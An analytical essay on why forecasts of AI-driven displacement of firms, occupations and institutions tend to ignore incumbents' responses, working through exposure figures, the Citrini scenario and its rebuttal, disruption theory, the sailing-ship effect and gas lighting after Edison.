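# Why forecasts of AI-driven displacement often ignore how incumbents fight back

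## What a displacement forecast claims, and how incumbents can respond

A displacement forecast is a claim that a named firm, occupation or institution will lose most of its customers, jobs or authority to a new technology, by a stated date or at a stated pace. Such forecasts were made before AI. In 1996 a leading observer predicted that the internet would "tear apart banking as we now know it". Instead, the big retail banks moved their services online and went on prospering, while most online-only banks failed, according to Birkinshaw (2023) in *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies*. More recently, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, according to Tawil (2026) in *The AI Labor Debate*.

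The incumbent is whoever does the work now, and the entrant is the firm or technology that would take it over. Displacement means the incumbent loses most of the customers, jobs or authority in question, so a bank that loses a tenth of its customers to an app has not been displaced.

Forecasters often don't make clear whose loss they mean. "AI will replace lawyers" could mean that law firms will lose their clients, that firms will keep their clients but stop hiring juniors, or that courts and bar associations will lose their say over who may give legal advice. These claims about firms, workers and institutional authority need different evidence, and the outcomes can move in opposite directions. Tawil gives a stylised example in which a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to watch over them. The shop cuts three jobs but keeps its customers. A forecast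 that "automation will hit supermarkets" is too vague to be judged right or wrong by that result.

### The chain behind the forecast

Anyone who makes a displacement forecast relies on four links, whether or not they write them down:

1. AI can do the task.
2. Somebody sells a product that does it.
3. Customers switch to that product.
4. The incumbent shrinks.

(When the incumbent is an occupation, the "customer" is the employer who pays for the labour.)

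The early links follow a distinction that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate inventing AI methods from building products, and both from a person's or firm's decision to use a product. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain from capability to social impact, with speed limits at each stage that vary a lot by field. Language models have made it relatively easy to build a translation app, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades because mistakes on the road can be dangerous and developers had to expand testing slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor are interested in society as a whole, so their chain has no separate stage for what happens to the incumbent, but a displacement forecast needs one.

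Diffusion, the spread of a technology into use after its invention, can take decades. Electric dynamos were common for nearly forty years before they raised measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around them.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do. It covers only the capability step of a displacement forecast and does not count lost jobs.

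People often treat exposure figures as job-loss figures. *How many jobs will AI eliminate?* (Candelon, Zuluaga Martínez and Cavin, 2025) describes how researchers usually build them. They list the tasks a technology can automate, find the occupations that contain those tasks, and add up every job in the occupations that pass some threshold. This method leaves out employers' decisions about whether to automate. The paper cites a group of MIT economists who took those decisions into account. They estimated that 36% of US private-sector jobs included at least one task that computer vision could automate, but that automating made economic sense for only 8%. The gap shows that far more jobs can be exposed to a technology than are worth automating, though the ratio applies to one technology at one level of cost and can't be carried over to language models.

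Researchers who produce or review exposure figures mostly agree that the figures do not forecast job losses. Merola, Ernst and Samaan, in *Workers' exposure to AI*, a brief from the International Labour Organization, write that the measures are based on a static view of tasks and cannot predict job displacement. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, an OpenAI report, sorts US jobs by exposure, how much the work needs a human, and how much demand would grow if prices fell. Richmond puts 18% of jobs at higher short-term risk of automation and 46% in a group with less immediate change, and warns that none of these categories is a job-loss forecast. OpenAI has some reason to play down job losses, so a sceptic may discount the percentages, but the warning still holds.

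The switching link is easier to observe. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI during the months from December 2025 to May 2026. Weighting firms by their number of employees gives a higher figure, 32% against 18% unweighted in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), since big firms use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted the bureau's data up to October 2026 and got 40.7% for firms with 250 or more staff, up from around 30% in February. (Anyone comparing these with figures from before November 2025 should know that the bureau widened its question that month, from AI in producing goods or services to AI in any business function.)

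All of these figures count firms that use AI at all, so they are weak evidence of how much work has moved. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of business use of ChatGPT, similarly treats adoption as the start of deployment, when a firm still has to find out where AI fits.

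Few businesses so far report that AI has reduced their employment. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) cites a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 that asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over six months. No change was reported by 95.7%, an increase by 2.3% and a decrease by 2.0%. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also reported no effect on employment over three years, though they expected a cut of 0.7% over the next three. This is decent evidence against the idea that using AI quickly leads to job losses. It is weaker evidence about displacement by rivals, because firms that AI-based competitors have already driven out of business don't answer surveys. Averages can also hide losses in one group. Tawil cites a Stanford preprint from November 2025 that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25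 in the most exposed occupations.

How fast customers will switch to AI is one of the main disputes in the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews both sides. One side argues that regulation, liability and slow organisational change would hold back adoption however capable the systems become. The other answers that highly capable systems might solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job, in which case the history of electricity is a poor guide. The debate gives much less attention to what incumbents do in the meantime.

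### The incumbent that stands still

Suppose a translation agency has thirty staff translators and two hundred business clients. The threat to it is real, since Narayanan and Kapoor name translators among the few occupations that have already seen substantial job losses. A new AI service offers translations at a tenth of the agency's price. A forecaster tests the service, finds that clients cannot tell its output from the agency's on two thirds of their documents, and predicts that the agency will lose most of its clients within two years.

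That reasoning assumes the agency won't respond during those two years. As clients leave, it keeps charging the same price and taking three days per document, its translators keep working without AI, and its owner never calls the trade association. The forecaster never stated these assumptions and would probably reject them if asked. They entered the forecast because the comparison used the agency's price and quality on the day of the test.

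The fixed-incumbent assumption is the premise, often unstated, that incumbents will keep their products, prices and political conduct unchanged. It tends to be one-sided, because the same forecasters assume that the AI service will get better and cheaper every year.

A forecaster who drops the assumption can still be pessimistic about the agency. Its owner may be slow, short of money or in denial, and a forecaster who has looked into this can predict that the agency will do nothing useful. The forecast then includes a judgement about the agency that others can check, which it lacked before.

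### Where the counter-moves act

A counter-move is anything an incumbent does because it is threatened. Birkinshaw, who followed 58 leading firms in six industries from 1990 to 2020, lists the responses that management scholars have studied. A firm can invest in the new technology at the expense of its old business, commit further to what it already does well, lobby regulators to restrict the newcomer, or buy the newcomer. If we add pricing, these options fall into four kinds: improving the old product, repricing it, adopting or buying the new technology, and using law and politics.

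An incumbent can weaken the switching link by improving its old product. The agency could promise same-day delivery, give each client a translator who knows its vocabulary, and accept liability for errors. The AI service would be as good as before, but clients would have less reason to switch to it. Adner and Snow (2010), in *'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats*, describe a variant in which a firm selling an old technology retreats to the customers who value it most. This is possible because customers want different things, and they treat it as a rational choice where others see managerial failure. The agency might specialize in court papers and pharmaceutical filings. Such a retreat can save the firm and still count as displacement if most of its clients have left.

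Repricing also affects whether clients switch. The agency might halve its rate for routine documents, or charge a monthly fee instead of a price per word. But a price cut reduces the agency's income even if every client stays, so a forecaster who counts clients and one who counts revenue will disagree about whether it worked.

Adopting the new technology breaks the chain later, between customers switching and the incumbent shrinking. The clients move to AI translation but buy it from the agency, which runs a model and has a translator check the results. This works best where the incumbent holds complementary assets, which are things customers still need and an entrant lacks, such as data, distribution, a trusted name or a licence. For the agency, these might be its archive of each client's past translations and its existing contracts. Buying the entrant, which a thirty-person agency could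 not afford, acts earlier, on the product link, because the buyer then decides whether the product stays on sale and at what price.

Law and politics can affect almost any link. If translators persuade a legislature to require a certified human's signature on official documents, clients cannot switch to AI for those documents, however good it is. A lawsuit over the texts that the entrant used for training might force its product off the market. Rules that make job cuts difficult, which Candelon and colleagues mention as a European constraint, act on the last link and protect workers more than firms. Some legal barriers exist before anybody feels threatened. Court reporters rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, Richmond notes, yet in most jurisdictions the law requires a human to certify each transcript. A campaign by reporters to keep that rule would be a counter-move,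 but the rule itself is an existing obstacle.

A firm has all four options, but some incumbents have fewer. Individual translators can learn to work with AI, accept lower pay, or organise, but they cannot buy the entrant. Institutions such as courts and licensing boards seldom compete on price and rely mostly on the law.

In Birkinshaw's study, every firm in pharmaceuticals, cars and utilities survived or merged. Most firms also survived in film, newspapers and banking, where the internet changed how customers used the product. These results look encouraging for incumbents, but the firms were among the largest in the world when the study period began, and survival didn't always mean doing well, since the newspapers that survived had low profits. A forecaster can't infer much from the results about a small agency or about the survivors' staff.

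### Prevented, delayed or shifted

If the agency responds and the response has some effect, the forecaster who predicted it would lose most of its clients in two years can be wrong in quite different ways.

If the signature rule passes, certified documents turn out to be most of the agency's business, and the clients stay for good, then the response has prevented the displacement and the forecaster got the outcome wrong.

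Faster service and lower prices may instead hold the clients for four years, until the AI service catches up on both. The forecaster then had the right outcome but the wrong date. Similarly, better carburettors and hybrid designs slowed carmakers' switch to electronic fuel injection by about a year, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption*. A year's delay matters a good deal if the forecast window is one to five years, but hardly at all if it is thirty.

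Or the agency adopts AI, keeps its clients and dismisses twenty-five of its thirty translators. The prediction about the agency has then failed, but a similar one about its translators would have come true, because the loss has shifted from the firm to its workers. Adoption need not end this way. Tawil points out that a firm whose productivity rises can move people to more valuable tasks or let them go, and much depends on which it chooses. Losses can also shift to others, such as smaller agencies that cannot afford the technology or clients who pay more because of the signature rule.

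Each of these errors needs a different correction. If incumbents are likely to prevent the displacement, the forecaster should lower its probability, and if they are likely to delay it, the forecaster should predict a later date. If they will probably shift the loss to someone else, the forecast may be right about the size of the loss and wrong about who bears it. An agency that is still open after two years is consistent with all three outcomes, and distinguishing them requires data on its headcount, its prices and whether its sales are rising or falling.

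One response can also delay the displacement of a technology while preventing that of many firms that make it, so the result depends on which of them the forecast is about. *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies*, the academic study behind the carburettor figure, covers the makers from 1979 to 1992 and concludes that their responses delayed the change of technology only temporarily but helped many of the firms survive.

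The line between delay and prevention is also blurry. INSEAD Knowledge mentions old technologies in typesetting and chip manufacture that held on for years or even decades. A ten-year delay is as good as prevention for a translator aged 55, but not for a bank deciding whether to give the agency a twenty-year loan.

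## Checking whether a forecast leaves out the incumbents' response

A reader can usually find the fixed-incumbent assumption in four steps:

1. Find the actor that loses in the forecast, and note whether it is a firm, an occupation or an institution. If there are several, take them one at a time.
2. List what that actor could do: improve, reprice, adopt or buy the new technology, or use law and politics.
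3. Mark which of these moves the forecaster models, and whether each one works.
4. Take the modelled moves out and see whether the headline number changes. Then add the missing ones and work out which way they would push it.

The third step needs some care because a forecaster may have considered a response and judged that it would fail. A forecaster who writes that the translation agency will halve its prices and lose its clients anyway has made a judgement about price cuts that others can dispute, whereas one who never mentions prices has not. The fourth step is needed because forecasters sometimes settle on a number without considering lobbying or retraining, then add a paragraph about them.

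### The Citrini scenario

On 22 February 2026, the small investment research firm Citrini Research published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028. The essay, better known as *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, grew out of a question from the investor Alap Shah. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 high. The preface calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction". A few days later, the firm's founder, James van Geelen, gave the scenario a 10 to 15% chance on Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots, according to the transcript in StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026). Many readers still took it for a forecast, so it's fair to assess it as one.

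In the story, companies replace office staff with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI. The people who lose their jobs spend less, so the companies that sold to them come under pressure, cut staff and buy more AI. This loop has "no natural brake", in the essay's words. By 2027 it has spread to the loans that finance software companies, and by mid-2028 it puts the mortgages of well-paid workers at risk.

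Share prices fell on the Monday after publication. The S&P 500 lost 1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7%. Small's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (2026) reported that the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each dropped more than 9%, and IBM 13%. It is hard to say how much of this the essay caused. None of those four companies appears in it, and WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) named President Trump's new tariffs as well as fears about AI. IBM faced a separate problem because Anthropic had just announced that its tools could handle COBOL, an old programming language at the core of IBM's legacy business, according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a work of fiction had "partly caused" the dip, which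 seems about right. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to the 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion that some listeners took for news. Van Geelen has said that the piece was a response to falls in software, fintech and private equity shares earlier in the year.

So does the essay assume that incumbents stand still? Mostly it doesn't, and that makes it a more interesting case than its reputation suggests.

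The scenario depends on incumbents adopting AI. Each firm's choice to do so is sensible, but together their choices wreck the economy. In the scenario, ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, reports slowing growth, cuts 15% of its staff and puts the savings into AI. Its customers do the same. ServiceNow charges by the number of people who use its software, so a customer that cuts 15% of its workforce also cancels 15% of its licences. The threatened firms become the most eager adopters because resisting would be worse for them, whereas in the usual stories about Kodak and Blockbuster, the incumbent resists the new technology and slowly fails.

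If we take this move out, as the fourth step requires, unemployment falls. Adoption protects the firm at its workers' expense, so including it can make a forecast about workers bleaker, although people tend to assume that counter-moves make displacement forecasts milder. In the essay, ServiceNow isn't displaced, but the growth of its new contracts slows from 23% to 14%. The firms that go under include Zendesk, a customer-service software company that defaults on its debt.

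Every price change in the essay is a loss for the incumbent. A software vendor that had expected to raise its price by 5% renews at a 30% discount after a buyer at a large company mentions that OpenAI's engineers could replace it entirely. New delivery apps pass 90 to 95% of the delivery fee to the driver, and DoorDash's margins collapse. Estate agents' commission for representing a buyer falls from 2.5–3% to under 1%. No vendor changes what it charges for, although one that loses revenue whenever its customers cut staff has an obvious reason to stop charging by the seat. Better products come up only briefly, in the claim that AI lets every firm add features quickly, so none stands out.

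Nobody in the essay sues an AI company or blocks an AI agent. The agents route payments around the card networks to avoid a fee of 2 to 3%, and the banks that depended on that fee don't sue or ask Congress for help. Home-buyers' AI agents search the databases of property listings, which in the US are mostly controlled by estate agents' own organisations. DoorDash lets the agents compare its prices with those of twenty rivals. Yet blocking was already an obvious move. In Metacast's *The DoorDash Problem*, a podcast episode about AI browsers, the host had been predicting for months that some app company would try to shut agents out rather than give up its customers. The essay does include lobbyists, but they are campaigning against a bill to share the returns of AI with the public.

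The essay also includes a government response, but it is too slow. Politicians debate a public claim on AI profits and direct payments to displaced workers, funded by borrowing and a tax on AI computing. Neither has passed by June 2028. State insurance regulators do act, but they deepen the crisis by tightening the rules on how much capital life insurers must hold against private loans. Two days after the essay's publication, Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reported that Shah was calling for a tax on windfall gains from AI, the kind of response missing from the essay.

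The 10.2% doesn't come from a calculation that a reader could rerun, so the last step can only show whether the omitted responses would raise or lower it. Platforms that blocked agents would slow the collapse of the middlemen, and a government that passed the transfers would support spending. Both would lower the figure. The legal moves that the forecast leaves out matter most for card companies, delivery apps and estate agents, and much less for software vendors, who have no obvious law to invoke when a customer writes its own program.

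### The rebuttal and the reply

The most prominent rebuttal was *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), from the trading firm Citadel Securities. It opens with data showing that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year, and with surveys showing that the share of people using generative AI every day at work was "unexpectedly stable". If AI were about to replace office workers, that share should be starting to rise sharply.

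The next argument is that adoption and computing power both have limits. New technologies have usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the remaining adopters gain less from them. If companies rushed to automate white-collar work, they would push up the price of computing power, and they would keep the humans wherever it rose above the price of their labour. Another argument, from accounting, is that demand can't collapse while measured output rises, since somebody must be buying the output. This is a weaker objection than it seems, because the economy in the essay is shrinking by 2027.

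The obstacles to displacement in Citadel's rebuttal are mostly constraints on AI companies and their customers, such as scarce electricity and slow reorganisation. The rebuttal does expect democratic governments facing mass displacement to change regulation and taxes, which is a counter-move. But threatened firms do no more to fight back in the rebuttal than in the essay, and arguably less. Both documents leave out incumbents' lawsuits and their blocking of AI agents, though they disagree about almost everything else.

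On the podcast, van Geelen agreed that software that improves itself won't necessarily spread in the same way, and said the essay's timeline for big companies was probably too aggressive. But he also gave a substantive answer on the S-curve, according to StationLM's transcript. The S-curve counts how many people adopt a technology, and van Geelen thinks it is more important to watch how much the technology does for people who already have it. Spellcheck, for example, had no adoption curve of its own because it arrived inside word processors that people already owned. The job postings include AI engineers, so a rising total could hide a fall in ordinary programming work. The cost of a given AI task may also have fallen by a factor of 10 to 30 in a year, which bears on Citadel's argument about expensive computing, although Citadel was describing prices after a surge in demand.

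In the interview, van Geelen also conceded that a delivery company is protected by its drivers and customers, which are complementary assets, rather than by its code. The essay had brushed this defence aside. The answer was that an agent told to find the cheapest burrito will choose on price, whichever app has the biggest network, and that restaurants and drivers could use agents to list themselves everywhere. That could happen if the big apps give the agents access.

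Other critics disputed the essay's economics. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular AI newsletter, argued that prices would fall as fast as wages and that governments have the tools to limit the damage, according to CHRO Association's round-up, *The blog post that rattled Wall Street*. Mowshowitz's larger complaint was that AI as capable as the essay describes would probably become superintelligent, which would be a much bigger concern than unemployment. On the other side, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause", a period of the industrial revolution in which British output per head grew while wages stagnated. This suggests that workers can lose out for decades even if Citadel is right about total output, but it isn't evidence about which firms survive.

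### Exposure figures read as job losses

The best-known exposure figure is probably still 47%, from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). It is their estimate of the share of US employment at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. People have repeated it ever since as the share of jobs that will disappear, but Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. They listed regulation and political activism among the things that could slow automation, and deliberately left such responses out of their estimate.

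The four steps are quick to apply to an exposure figure because it doesn't include anyone's actions, so there is nothing to take out in step four. Anyone who reads the figure as a count of lost jobs has to make assumptions about behaviour, usually without noticing. They assume that every employer automates everything it can at once, while workers and customers carry on as before.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that an occupation has 100,000 workers and an exposure of 60%. Treating exposure as a forecast gives 60,000 lost jobs. But suppose employers find only a third of the exposed work worth automating. That removes a fifth of the work and leaves 80,000 jobs. If employers then pass on some of the savings through lower prices and customers buy 10% more, the number of jobs rises to 88,000. The loss is 12,000 jobs, a fifth of the original forecast. Harsher assumptions would give a much bigger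 loss, and an entrant with no staff might take the customers and leave the employers with nothing to automate. The 60% exposure figure doesn't account for any of these decisions by employers, customers and entrants.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how a path of AI capability would affect wages, output and unemployment up to 2030. The model includes one response that exposure figures leave out, which is that workers who lose their jobs look for new ones in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI adds a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The wide range reflects how little anyone knows. The paper also reports a survey of US adults, whose median answers imply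 a 4% fall in cognitive employment by 2030, far less than either the 47% or the Citrini essay would lead people to expect.

Peter McCrory, one of the paper's co-authors, is Anthropic's head of economics. Two months earlier, he had written that the company did not "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). That is consistent with an extreme scenario for 2030, but it means that anyone who reads exposure as a description of the present is wrong so far.

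### How much of slow diffusion is resistance?

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* has the opposite problem. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, but their forecast is about society as a whole, so the first step identifies no particular loser. A reader could easily misread it as a forecast that incumbents are safe for that long.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay mostly to inertia and caution, with regulation as a further limit. Their main examples, electrified factories and self-driving cars, involve very little resistance from incumbents. They do expect one response from workers, which is that more and more jobs will consist of directing and supervising AI. They don't estimate how much of the delay comes from inertia and how much from resistance, and it may be impossible to separate the two cleanly. A hospital that asks for another year of evidence on an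 AI tool may be careful, disorganised or protecting its doctors, and its managers may not know which.

The distinction still matters because inertia and resistance change differently over time. Inertia weakens as products become easier to install, but resistance tends to grow with the threat, since a profession has much more reason to lobby against a tool that takes half its work than one that takes 1%. A forecaster who treats the whole delay as inertia will expect it to shrink steadily and may not anticipate a late fight over licensing.

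A forecaster can also count incumbents' resistance twice. The speed at which earlier technologies spread already reflects the delay that past incumbents caused, so a forecast based on that speed shouldn't be slowed again for lawsuits in general. The adjustment should cover only the difference between this incumbent and a typical past one, such as stronger licensing protection or a weaker lobby.

Van Geelen's spellcheck argument is a good answer to the point about inertia, because people can adopt AI without reorganizing their work if it arrives as a feature in software they already use. It is weaker on resistance, since a bar association can forbid a feature as easily as a separate product. The argument also implies that fast diffusion of this kind would often happen through incumbents, which van Geelen didn't draw out on the podcast. The companies best placed to add features to widely used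 software are the ones that already sell it.

The critics' other answer is that very capable systems could solve their own deployment problems, which would remove the inertia altogether. The evidence so far favours those who expect slow change. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives use AI for few hours a week, and weekly hours measure intensity, the variable that van Geelen prefers. But surveys like this will miss features that people use without thinking of them as AI, and they describe systems that nobody would call capable of managing their own rollout.

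Inertia can also hurt incumbents, because a new firm has no old organisation to rebuild. If customers switch easily while established companies take ten years to reorganise, the slowness that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is a reason to expect those companies to be displaced. A forecast that AI will change the economy slowly can therefore be right even if a particular firm is displaced quickly.

### Why forecasters leave the response out

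Forecasts leave out incumbents' responses partly because AI capability is easier to measure and extrapolate. Van Geelen said on the podcast that the scenario began with the length of task an AI agent could do alone, which had grown from about two minutes to between eight and sixteen hours in two years, and the essay extended that trend. Lawsuits have no similar trend to extend, because what a company decides to do in 2027 depends on what its rivals, its board and the courts do in the meantime. Employment outcomes are also hard to measure and forecast. Van Geelen complained that nobody collects good data on white-collar work, and Citadel's rebuttal includes the jibe that economists can barely forecast payrolls two months ahead. These difficulties don't fully justify the omission, because price lists, court filings and draft bills are public, and a forecaster can learn about an incumbent's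 intentions from them.

Another reason forecasts leave out the incumbents' response is the stories that forecasters learn from. The Citrini essay uses three famous failures, Kodak, Blockbuster and BlackBerry, to show how incumbents normally behave. The theory behind this picture comes from *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), by the Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen. A newcomer begins with a cheaper and worse product, and sells it to customers the established firm doesn't much want. The established firm keeps improving its own product for its best customers, until it offers more than most people need. Meanwhile the newcomer's product becomes good enough for everybody else, and they switch. The established firm could have made the cheap product too, but its most profitable customers weren't asking for it. This theory is the best support for the fixed-incumbent assumption,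 since it gives a reason why a capable, well-run company would fail to respond.

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They asked industry experts whether each of 77 cases that Christensen and Michael Raynor had used as examples fitted four elements of the theory.

| Element of the theory | Cases that fit, out of 77 |
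|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their existing products | 53 |
| The improvements outran what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Critics of Christensen like to quote the figure of 7 complete matches, which is a little unfair. Only 17 cases pass the second test, so no more than 17 could have passed all four. But if the four elements were unrelated, we would expect four or five complete matches by chance. Seven is not much more than that, which counts against a theory in which each element is supposed to lead to the next.

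The third row matters most to a forecaster. In 30 of the 77 cases, the experts did not see an incumbent that could have responded but failed to. Some incumbents in those 30 cases may have responded well, and others may have had no good response available. So only about three fifths of the theory's own examples involve a capable incumbent that failed to respond.

The 48 in the fourth row is a poor guide to how often threatened firms fail, because Christensen and Raynor picked these cases to illustrate disruption. Even so, 29 of the incumbents didn't flounder. Birkinshaw's sample, in which most firms survived, is biased towards very big companies, but it is a better guide because picking firms before the outcome is known avoids most of this selection bias.

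Christensen, Raynor and Rory McDonald restated the theory later the same year in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*. They argued that disruption is a process, that some disruptive newcomers fail, and that the definition doesn't require success. They also warned incumbents not to overreact by dismantling a business that still makes money. On this reading, the 29 surviving incumbents don't count against the theory. A defender could add that some of the 77 cases were still unfolding when the experts gave their answers, and that the survey rests on a small number of judgements about each case. These are reasonable replies, but the theory loses most of its use for forecasting if it no longer implies that the incumbent fails. Anyone who cites it to predict the fall of a particular company is relying on the older, bolder version, which did badly in the survey.

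Finally, forecasters have incentives to leave out the incumbents' response, though the evidence for this is thinner. Van Geelen said his essay was for investors, who by his account don't mind if nine scenarios out of ten are wrong so long as one makes money. They want a vivid bad case, and a scenario in which the card companies delayed everything in court for four years would have been less useful to them and much less interesting to everyone else. The essay got about 30 million views, and van Geelen said that a piece meant for the general public would have been more optimistic. AI companies have their own reason to make the technology sound unstoppable, since they are selling it. But McCrory works for one of them and reported no significant effect on jobs, so knowing a forecaster's employer is a poor substitute for checking which incumbent responses the forecast includes.

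## Estimating how far the threatened technology can improve

Some of the translation agency's clients will stay if the agency improves its existing service. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much better the service could get and whether the arrival of AI will make it improve faster. Suppose the agency has become about 3% more productive every year for a decade. Extending that trend already accounts for ordinary improvement, so the forecaster should add more only if the threat speeds it up.

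Scholars call such a speed-up the sailing-ship effect. *The 'sailing-ship effect' as a technological principle* (De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, 2021) defines it as improvements that people intentionally seek in an old technology as a rival emerges. Intention matters because an old product can also get better through luck, or through work that began before anyone saw the threat.

### Sail against steam

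The sailing ship effect is named after the nineteenth-century contest between sailing ships and steamships. Filatrella and De Liso (2019), in *Predicting one type of technological motion?*, trace the example to S. C. Gilfillan's 1935 writing on shipbuilding. W. H. Ward later called the effect a "last gasp" by an old technology that a newer one threatens to replace. The popular version of the claim is that sailing ships improved more in the 50 years after the steamship arrived than in the previous 300, as Rickard puts it in *The Sailing Ship Effect*, a blog post that quotes Ward.

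Sailing ships did improve. Cannon found in a thesis on their performance that the average windjammer, a large cargo ship of the late nineteenth century, carried more and sailed better into the wind than the clippers before it. The dispute is over why they improved, and much of it is about dates.

In *The "sailing ship effect"*, Mendonça (2013) combined shipping statistics with a review of maritime history and found no sailing ship effect in the original case, because sailing ships modernised before steamships were effective competitors. Other evidence also points to early improvement. Average sailing speeds in a moderate breeze rose by about a third between 1780 and 1830, decades before steamers could compete for long-distance freight. In *Shipping in the London coal trade, 1700–1860*, Solar, Buxton Dunn and Kane (2024) studied more than 40,000 voyages and found rapid, if irregular, growth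 in labour productivity under sail, as ships made more voyages a year with smaller crews. Some of the gains came from changes on land, such as new wagonways that made the trade less seasonal.

De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?*, came to the opposite conclusion with a new statistical analysis. They describe a contest of about 60 years that led to unexpectedly large advances in sail. Filatrella and De Liso had earlier dated the threat from the 1820s, when steamships began to appear. A better hull launched in 1840 could then be a response to steam, but not if the threat began only around the early 1860s, when steamers could carry freight over long distances. So the two sides may disagree partly about when a threat begins, and more data won't settle that.

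Two papers by Bruno Damásio and Sandro Mendonça show the uses and limits of statistical evidence. *Modeling insurgent-incumbent dynamics* (2018) covers the British merchant fleet from 1814 to 1865, and *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time* (2022) covers 1865 to 1914. Both measure progress by the average tonnage of each kind of ship, since larger hulls carry cargo more cheaply, and both control for GDP.

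They began with a standard linear test of whether last year's growth in the size of steamships helps to predict this year's growth in the size of sailing ships, and the reverse. They found no link in either direction, before or after 1865. They then sorted each year's growth into five bands, from very slow to very fast, and tested whether last year's band for one kind of ship changed the odds for the other. This method can detect relationships that a linear test misses. It showed that before 1865, growth in the size of steamships depended on growth in the size of sailing ships, but not the reverse. After 1865, growth in the size of sailing ships followed that of steamships.

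The later result gives the sailing-ship effect some support, but less than it seems to. The test detects that sail's growth depended on steam's, but not whether steam's growth raised or lowered it, so fast growth in steamships may have made slow growth in sailing ships more likely. The data are also thin, with about fifty yearly observations in each period. In the later equation for sail, steam's past has a weight of 5.5 and sail's own past a weight of 4.7, with standard errors of about 2.0 and 2.6. Damásio and Mendonça treat steam as the driver because only its weight passes the usual threshold for significance, but the difference between the weights is much smaller than either standard error.

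Average tonnage can also rise without any ship improving. In a made-up example, a fleet has 60 small ships of 300 tons and 40 large ones of 1,000 tons, an average of 580. If steam takes over the short routes and drives out 40 of the small ships, the average rises 32%, to 767 tons.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1972 that the sailing-ship effect, in which a new technology spurs firms to improve the old one, was significant and widespread. Howells (2000), in *The response of old technology incumbents to technological competition*, re-examined two cases that others had treated as model examples and found that in neither did the firms deliberately speed up innovation in their old technology. Howells concluded that the effect is probably rare, if it happens at all. Two cases can't show how rare it is, but the failure of two model examples weakens the evidence for it.

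A sensible default is to assume that the old technology keeps improving at its existing rate, and to add a speed-up only where there is specific evidence for one, such as a bigger research budget. If Mendonça is right, sailing ships were improving before steam threatened them, and a forecaster who held them at their 1820 standard would have been badly wrong. The finding therefore doesn't support assuming that the old technology stays fixed, though it is sometimes convenient for people who expect incumbents to collapse.

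### Gas lighting after Edison

Gas lighting shows how long a threatened product can last, and we know what people at the time expected. In July 1877, gas shares fell by about a twelfth on average after news of a Russian engineer's improved electric lamp, according to The Spectator, a British weekly. A bigger scare came in October 1878, when Thomas Edison, famous for the phonograph, announced a way to "subdivide" the electric light, splitting it among many lamps mild enough for ordinary rooms. A New York newspaper added that it would cost about a twentieth as much as gas. Edison's agent in London, George Gouraud, telegraphed him about a "panic in gas shares", and The Spectator put the fall at 5 to 10% in many companies.

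The magazine's news column predicted a revolution in lighting that would take "at least two years to complete". This was correct but not very helpful, because it set no upper limit. The leading article in The Spectator that week was more careful. Its writer thought gas might lose its dominance "in due time", doubted the price, and pointed out that gas companies could distribute electric light themselves.

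Edison did not show the public a practical lamp until the end of 1879. Gas shares then fell by another 5 to 10%, and the best forecast appeared a few days later in The Spectator. *Mr. Edison's New Achievement* predicted that competition would push the gas companies' directors, who had enjoyed a monopoly, into experiments they had avoided, such as cutting the price of gas to see whether people would use it for heating. They would also find savings they had had little reason to look for. Gas might then withstand the competition and keep paying investors a steady 5%.

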